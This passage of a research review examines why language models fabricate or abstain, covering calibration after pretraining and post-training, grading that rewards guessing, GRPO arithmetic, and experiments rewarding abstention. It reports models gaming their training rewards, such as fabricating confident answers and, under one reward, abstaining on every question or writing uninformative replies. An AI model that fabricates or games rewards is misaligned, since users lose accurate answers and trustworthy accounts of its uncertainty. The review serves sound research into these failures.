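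The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which earlier work only partly supports. The adjustment also has to be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make Paris less likely, the model must change its probabilities from the first token, before the phrasing is settled. It therefore needs an early estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris, but not of whether Paris is right. The researchers prove that, given such estimates, a small addition to the model could make the adjustment.

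The theory predicts calibration only for models trained with the next-token loss, and only when they can predict their own answers. Strictly, it also applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, could be an exception. Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on it, but the prompts listed the possible answers.

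### What happened in 650 experiments

The researchers tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and mathematics problems from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. Every prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and checked whether the most common answer was right. They ran more than 650 experiments.

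| Model and style of answer | Did the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, step by step | No | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Post-trained, short phrase or sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained, step by step | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

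Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options. When confidence is measured over the meanings of answers, a small model can apparently be wrong much more often than a large one and still be just as well calibrated.

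Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to see which part of post-training harms calibration. The base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through preference training and was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss and preference training replaces it. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the preference-trained version had received more training as well as a different kind.

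A simple case shows why rewards encourage overconfidence. Suppose that what a model has learned makes answer A right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and that the model writes A with probability $s$. The next-token loss is lowest at $s=0.6$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

$$0.6s+0.4(1-s)=0.4+0.2s,$$

which is highest at $s=1$. A model trained only on this reward would write A in every sample, so its confidence would be 100% and its accuracy 60%. Real training often includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, as InstructGPT's did, which limits the effect.

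If calibration depends on the training loss, more supervised training should improve it, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. Supervised training reduced the average calibration error to 0.034. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence itself. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so it is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to other questions.

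Fine-tuning has no clear pattern of effects on calibration in models that also take images as input. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared LLaVA and Qwen-VL models before and after fine-tuning, and calibration on questions about pictures improved more often than it got worse. Fine-tuning therefore does not in itself make calibration worse.

### When base models reason step by step

The theory makes an exception for reasoning because, before working through a hard problem, a model usually can't predict which answer it will reach. Pretraining therefore has no easy way to correct the model's confidence in that answer.

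Base models were unexpectedly underconfident when they reasoned through GSM8K problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often had only a weak lead. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions give 72 as the answer and the other 20 give various other answers, the model's confidence in 72 is 60%, even though the leading answer to such questions is almost always right. The same models were well calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

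Nakkiran and colleagues tested the foresight explanation directly. They gave base Qwen2.5 models of five sizes a small trainable add-on and trained it to produce each model's eventual answers to GSM8K problems immediately, in the same proportions as the model. Where the add-on did this well, the original model was also well calibrated. It did badly on step-by-step answers and on the smallest model's full-sentence answers, which were the cases with high calibration errors. The training didn't use the problems' correct answers, so the add-on's success can't simply reflect the model's skill at mathematics.

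### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Raising the temperature can correct exaggerated confidence, but it can't restore a lost difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that post-training can weaken this difference too. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, drawing 12 answers per question. They tested whether greater variation in meaning among the answers predicted a mistake. The paper calls the result calibration, but the figures are AUROC scores, given here as percentages.

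| How the 12 answers were drawn | Base, TriviaQA | Chat, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Chat, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from one wording of the question | 87.5 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| Two from each of six wordings | 88.1 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

When each question was asked in only one wording, the chat version was eight to ten points worse than the base model at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Paraphrasing the question recovered about half of that loss but made almost no difference to the base model. A chat model may thus give the same wrong answer 12 times to one wording and a different answer to another, so agreement among its samples is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training made the model too dependent on exact wording. The comparison covers only one pair of Llama 2 models, from 2023.

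One advantage of chat models is that people can ask them how sure they are. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), the probabilities that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than their token probabilities, even after a temperature correction. The models had to be asked for a number, so the result is little evidence of how often they volunteer doubt.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

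A model might also contain information about whether it should answer but make little use of it when writing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Some of the questions they used have no definite answer, and others come with a text that lacks the information needed to answer them.

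The researchers collected the tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know" and compared them with all other tokens just before the model starts to write. If $z_c$ is the highest raw score of any token that begins an answer and $z_a$ the highest of any that begins an abstention, the margin is

$$\Delta=z_c-z_a.$$

A positive margin favours answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the best opening for an answer was about $e^{3.25}\approx26$ times as probable as the best opening for an abstention. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

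The mean AUROC was 0.811, which means that a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The margin favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the questions they could have answered. A general push towards abstention would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

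Better evidence that information gets lost on the way to the output comes from the components that produce the margin, since the margin is itself nearly the output. Nguyen and colleagues found that a median of about 5% of each model's components had a marked influence on the choice to answer or abstain. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the result. A small classifier trained on these components' contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin and 69.4% for a similar classifier using the same number of other components. The influential components therefore held information that the models' own choices didn't fully use. Some of the gain came from training the classifier on the same kinds of question it was tested on, since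 its advantage shrank to 6.9 points on two new datasets.

Even the most knowledgeable reader couldn't answer these questions, so the study doesn't test whether a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge. It also included no base models, so it can't show whether the signals come from pretraining or whether post-training made models worse at using them.

Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to their largest pretrained model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model's answers would be right. After training on trivia, this output separated new trivia questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. It scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on a story-completion test, and its confidence on unfamiliar tasks was badly calibrated, usually too low.

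Such a predictor could succeed only by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check, the researchers took two models of similar ability with different pretraining data and had each predict both models' success. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success, which suggests that a small part of the signal is specific to what a model has learned. But the researchers had retrained the whole network along with the new output, so the result shows that a pretrained model can learn to predict its own mistakes. It doesn't show that the network already contained this information before the retraining.

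## Whether post-training replaced avoidance with fabrication

Base models left many questions unanswered, and chat assistants are notorious for answering confidently and wrongly. It is tempting to conclude that post-training exchanged one fault for the other. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Base models often met questions they couldn't answer with non-answers.
2. Post-training removed the non-answers.
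3. False answers took their place more often than honest abstentions did.
4. The training caused this.

There is strong evidence that post-training removed the non-answers. In An, Kim and Kim's study, human raters accepted 93% of replies from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% from its base version. The evidence for the other three premises is weaker.

### Base models fabricated before post-training

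Base models gave non-answers both to questions they couldn't answer and to questions they could. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, avoidance didn't generally rise with difficulty, so the non-answers were mostly not caution that post-training removed. Base models also fabricated freely once the prompt made it clear that an answer came next. When Lacker asked GPT-3 the nonsense question of how many bonks are in a quoit, it gave a number, and the models in the list experiments made up items after the true ones ran out.

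Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect this, even from a model whose training text contains no errors. Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. They turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a reply if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the smallest number of plausible false replies to any question. They test the classifier on a mixture of true replies and random false ones, in equal parts. If it misjudges a fraction $m$ of them, the share of false replies that the model writes satisfies

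$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2m-\frac{V}{E}-\delta.$$

Here $V$ is the largest number of valid replies to any question. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the replies the classifier accepts and how often those replies occur in the training source.

Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80 people out of 100 and spreads its guesses evenly over the year for the other 20. Each question has one valid reply and 364 false ones. For the 20 unknown people, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all the dates, including the right ones. It misclassifies 20% of the true replies and none of the false ones, so $m=0.1$. The model gives the accepted replies the same frequencies as its source does, so $\delta=0$ and the error rate must be at least $0.2-1/364$, or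 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%.

The model could avoid every error by saying "I don't know" about those 20 people. But if the source always gives a date after such a question, that reply would be a bad prediction of the text, and $\delta$ would rise to 0.2. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because when $\delta$ is large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss. This pushes the model back towards naming a date.

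How many facts a model is missing can be estimated from how many it saw only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only one about their subject, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. (The one-off birthdays themselves needn't be the ones it gets wrong.) For $N$ training examples, of which a fraction $s$ are one-offs, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

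$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

With $s=0.2$, $E=364$, $\delta=0$ and 100 million examples, the bound is about 18%. With one million examples it is about 8%, so the rule that errors match the share of one-offs holds only with a lot of data.

The fraction $s$ excludes training examples in which the reply was "I don't know". If such replies are common in the source, the bound falls, and a calibrated model can give them too. So the theory is compatible with a base model that fabricates in some contexts and abstains in others. But it treats the training data as questions paired with replies, drawn from the same source as the test questions, an assumption Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. It has no obvious way to represent a question followed by another question, as on an exam sheet. The proof gives a reason to expect fabrication when a base model answers,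 but doesn't predict how often it will answer.

Models can also give false answers for reasons other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before replying, spelled the word out and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model being poorly suited to the task. They also argue that language models don't have to fabricate. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but post-training doesn't have to preserve that kind of calibration.

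### More false answers can mean a lower error rate

The claim that false answers replaced non-answers can be true in two senses. The invented figures below show what might happen to 100 questions.

| Reply | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive completion | 60 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 20 | 50 |
| False answer | 20 | 45 |
| Abstention | 0 | 5 |

The number of false answers more than doubles, and the model rarely abstains, but the share of attempted answers that are false falls from 50% to 47%. Users see more fabrications, although the model is no more likely to fabricate when it tries to answer. InstructGPT's fabrication rates don't show whether post-training replaced avoidance with fabrication, because they come from tasks that supplied the facts.

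### Abstention after each stage of training

AbstentionBench, the collection of questions that a model should not answer outright, comes closer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 base models and released for each stage of post-training. The table gives average accuracy on answerable questions and recall on those that call for abstention. The last row is Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1.

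| Training so far | 8B accuracy | 8B recall | 70B accuracy | 70B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Preference training | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Verifiable-reward training | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Meta's chat version | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Instruction tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, such as those with a false premise or no known answer. But abstention got worse on questions with missing context, with a sharp drop during instruction tuning. That drop probably explains why the smaller model's average didn't improve at that stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions.

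Verifiable-reward training then lowered average recall by 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger. Both changes are small, but they are in the direction expected from a reward that gives nothing for abstaining. Over the whole post-training sequence, abstention rose in both models, which counts against the simple claim that post-training replaced avoidance with fabrication. Some of the rise may come from overlap between training and test data, because Tülu's training data included the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources.

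The evidence that post-training replaced avoidance with fabrication is stronger for models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had a recall of 0.46, compared with 0.66 for the chat model from which it was made. The reasoning model s1.1 had 0.43, compared with 0.71 for its parent, Qwen2.5 32B. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average drop as 24%, but it is 24 percentage points, and the relative drops are 30% and 39%. Both reasoning models were more accurate than their parents on answerable questions. The drop in recall may not occur in every reasoning model, since OpenAI's o1 scored 0.66, about the same as most of the chat models.

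The team made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in school mathematics and science problems. A problem about a shopper might be reduced to "How much change does she get?" The reasoning models often invented the missing details and then solved the resulting problem. Raising s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention either failed to improve or got worse. Here a definite answer based on invented details did replace an honest abstention, but the abstention came from a post-trained chat model, not a base model.

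### How the benchmark treats evasive completions

The comparison with base models is less reliable than the one between post-trained models. According to the appendix, the instruction-tuned models received prompts in chat templates, which implies that the base models received plain questions. Earlier tests of Llama and DeepSeek show that some base models are especially likely to continue plain questions instead of answering them.

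The judge's instructions describe an abstention as an explicit expression of uncertainty and a non-abstention as a direct answer without caveats. Evasive text usually fits neither description.

Some evasive completions could easily pass as abstentions, because the instructions count a request for clarification as an abstention. Given the question about a dog's dose of medicine, a base model might write "How much does she weigh?" as the next item on a worksheet, and a judge could reasonably read this as a request for the missing fact. If such cases were common, the base models' recall of 0.44 and 0.49 includes some evasion, and post-training increased honest abstention by more than the table suggests. If the judge usually labeled evasive text "No", the figures are closer to the true rate of abstention.

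Evasion also lowers measured accuracy, because a base model that replies to an answerable question with another question gets no credit for knowing the answer. Some of the rise in accuracy from 0.42 to 0.65 during instruction tuning may therefore come from non-answers turning into correct answers. The benchmark doesn't separate non-answers from wrong answers, so a reply that failed to abstain wasn't necessarily a fabrication.

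### Fabrication rates in newer models

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on short questions, with explicit instructions to say "I don't know" when uncertain. On the factual questions in PopQA, the larger model gave wrong answers 71.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 22.3%, so it must have answered about 20% of all questions correctly and abstained on about 8%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining almost nine times out of ten. The smaller model was wrong on 82.2% of the questions.

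These models give false answers far more often than they abstain, even when instructed to abstain. The experiment didn't include the base versions, so it doesn't show what the false answers replaced.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, late 2026) measured false statements in the reasoning that models write before they answer. On trivia questions, 27% to 46% of the reasoning sentences contained at least one false statement, depending on the model. A false statement in the reasoning doesn't always lead to a false answer, so these rates aren't comparable with the one for PopQA. The paper tested open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families with at most 30 billion parameters. Neither set of figures is a good estimate for the much stronger commercial models of late 2026.

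### Demonstrations beyond a model's knowledge

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the best-known argument that training causes fabrication. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a simple program that looks facts up in the graph and writes them out. A demonstration that gives "Solo" as the title of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches this lookup only if the model already has the fact. Otherwise, it teaches the model to make up a title.

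Schulman also predicted that training a small model on ChatGPT's replies would make it fabricate more, because the replies would contain facts that the small model hadn't learned. This might explain why the two reasoning models abstained less than their parent models, since both were trained to reason by imitating a larger model's solutions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards favouring definite answers caused the drop, but Schulman's explanation seems at least as plausible for these two models.

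Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first measured which facts the model could recall. For each factual question, they prompted it with ten different sets of four solved examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 random samples per set, for a total of 170 answers. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 was correct, and 36% of the facts were unknown. For instance, the model never placed Benedict in Hubbard County; its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

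The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. If $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples it had learned, as fractions of the dataset, its accuracy on new questions was close to

$$36.9+7.3k-8.3u$$

percent. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, learning all the known examples takes accuracy to about 40.6%. Learning all the unknown ones as well brings it down to 36.4%. The damage extended to other kinds of fact, so training on where obscure places are could harm answers about who founded a company.

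The effect depended on how long the training lasted. The model did best after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the dataset then made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned the whole dataset, and the unknown facts clearly harmed its performance. In the most extreme case, training for 50 passes on unknown facts alone reduced accuracy to 55.8% on questions that the base model had always answered correctly under greedy decoding. Training for as long on facts that the base model sometimes got right left accuracy on the same questions at 97.5%.

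This is good causal evidence because the researchers controlled the mixture and kept the dataset size fixed. But the fine-tuned model answered every question, so the experiments show wrong answers replacing right ones, not guesses replacing abstentions. They also used only one model and very short answers.

The harm may have another cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a later study, cites work by Sun and colleagues finding that when a model learns a new fact, the words of the new answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned the answer "Solo" might give it in reply to questions about other films. Such a model would be confusing facts rather than following a learned habit of guessing.

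*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) fits Schulman's account better. It reports that a model's false answers tend to mirror the responses that its fine-tuning data gave to unfamiliar examples. A model fine-tuned to give specific names and dates for those examples will also produce them on other unfamiliar questions, but if the responses are "I don't know", it should learn to say that instead.

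Gekhman and colleagues tried this by relabeling the unknown half of a dataset. The table gives percentages of all test questions, calculated from the reported accuracy and the share of questions answered.

| Label on unknown examples | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
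| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, the new labels cut wrong answers by about 35 percentage points and right answers by about seven. The questions and the model were the same, so the choice of label determined whether the model guessed or abstained. This is the clearest support for the claim that training can cause a model to fabricate answers instead of honestly abstaining.

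Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta kept Llama 3's instruction-tuning examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining. That may help explain why Meta's 8B chat model abstained more than Tülu's version of the same base model, with a recall of 0.66 against 0.51. At 70B, however, Meta's version had no such advantage.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Even with perfect demonstrations, the way developers score answers could encourage guessing. Tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else reward lucky guesses, as does training with verifiable rewards. Under this scoring, guessing a person's birthday at random earns more points on average than answering "I don't know".

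A penalty for errors changes this. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, its average score for answering is

$$p-\lambda(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. At 60% confidence, answering scores $0.6-3\times0.4=-0.6$ on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. At 80% it scores 0.2.

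Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric may score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications. They propose adding a confidence target $t$ to the instructions of existing tests and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3, though the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake.

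How confident a model should be before answering depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that answers at 60% confidence does well if a wrong answer loses one point and badly if it loses three. If the instructions state the penalty, the model can adjust its confidence threshold and do well in both cases. Some school exams already announce a penalty for wrong answers for similar reasons.

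Grading a finished model doesn't change it, so the argument relies on the plausible assumption that developers choose training methods that raise their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues don't test whether a model trained for differently graded benchmarks would fabricate less. The link is more direct in verifiable-reward training, where the score is the training signal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, Vempala argues that post-training encourages fabrication by penalising "I don't know" as much as an error.

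The arithmetic of GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, shows what equal treatment means. The model writes several replies to a question, and each reply gets an advantage

$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $r$ is its reward. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that two of eight replies are right, three are wrong and three say "I don't know". The right ones get an advantage of about 1.73, and the other six all get about −0.58. Training discourages abstention exactly as much as it discourages error, but an attempt at least has a chance of being right next time.

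### When a correct answer rewards a false statement

Rewarding only the final answer can also teach a model specific false claims. In an illustration by Atmakuru and Goyal, the reasoning contains a claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona, followed by a retraction and the correct final answer, "Mount Everest". The reward applies to the whole text, so training also makes the claim about Arizona more likely.

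The researchers trained six models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets and collected false statements from replies that had earned a reward. GPT-4.1-mini identified the statements and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood among the four options. The researchers then compared how often a model chose the falsehood before and after the update that rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set, it rose by only 0.17 points.

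Retracting a falsehood made almost no difference to how strongly training reinforced it. On the trivia questions, the average increase for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by less than 0.1 points. The increase was larger for falsehoods from harder questions, which GRPO's advantage formula may explain. If only one of eight replies is right, its advantage is about 2.65, whereas if six are right, each has an advantage of about 0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces a falsehood much more strongly when it appears in the only correct reply to a hard question.

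The training also made abstention less likely. The researchers replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", making it the correct answer, and the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training than before. The largest drop was in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 41.6% to 24.0%. Falsehoods from outside the training set showed no consistent change.

Here a reward for correct answers directly strengthened fabrications and weakened a form of abstention. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a falsehood from a list may not write it without the list. They also found that the probability of writing the false statements after the original questions rose sharply, and that test is closer to ordinary use. An increase of about five points is modest for a single statement, but the models write many false statements during training.

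### Training that rewards abstention

If the reward is part of the cause, changing it should change the result. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 for any reply that didn't contradict documents from the web and 0 for any reply that did. Another language model compared the replies with the documents. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

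A model could maximise this reward by never answering. A penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged this, since the original answered nearly every question. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative replies.

| Qwen3-8B on PopQA | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| After | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |

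The percentages for right answers, and for abstentions before training, are calculated from the paper's other figures. The model mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. If the extra abstentions had fallen at random, the share of right answers would have dropped to about 10%. Wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% on average across PopQA and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The abstract gives the reductions on the two sets as 44.4% and 21.7%, but these are percentage points.

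The training barely changed how many questions the model could answer correctly. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy on PopQA was 20.2% before the training and 20.6% after it, and accuracy on GPQA was 48.2% before and 48.8% after. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When the team instead trained the model with a reward for general quality, as judged by another language model, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

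Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, set an explicit price on abstention. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a fixed amount $a$. Answering is worth $2p-1$ on average, so a model should answer only if

$$p>\frac{1+a}{2}.$$

For $a=0.3$, the threshold is 65%. For $a=-0.5$, it is 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing on a question with four options. Abstaining on such a question should then never be better than answering, and neither of the two trained models abstained on any four-option medical question with that setting.

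With $a=0.3$, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers on the medical questions fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it abstained on 41.0%. Its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, a much larger drop than in Chen and colleagues' model. The trained model still scored higher under the rule it was trained on, at about 0.50 per question, than it would have by answering everything, which would have scored $0.675-0.325=0.35$.

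Trained with the same reward, the smaller Granite-3.3-2B answered "I don't know" to every question. It had been right only 46.8% of the time, so answering everything would have scored about −0.06 per question, while always abstaining scored 0.3. It could have scored higher by answering only the questions it had more than a 65% chance of getting right, but it didn't learn to pick them out. These results are rough because the test set contained only about 100 questions.

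On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time when offered the chance, so reinforcement learning had almost no examples of "I don't know" to reward. After reinforcement learning with $a=-0.25$, the model never abstained. Jha and colleagues first had to teach the reply through supervised training, by labelling a random 30% of medical questions "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems with $a=-0.5$, the model abstained on 39% of them and was wrong on 26%, down from 54%. Its share of right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.
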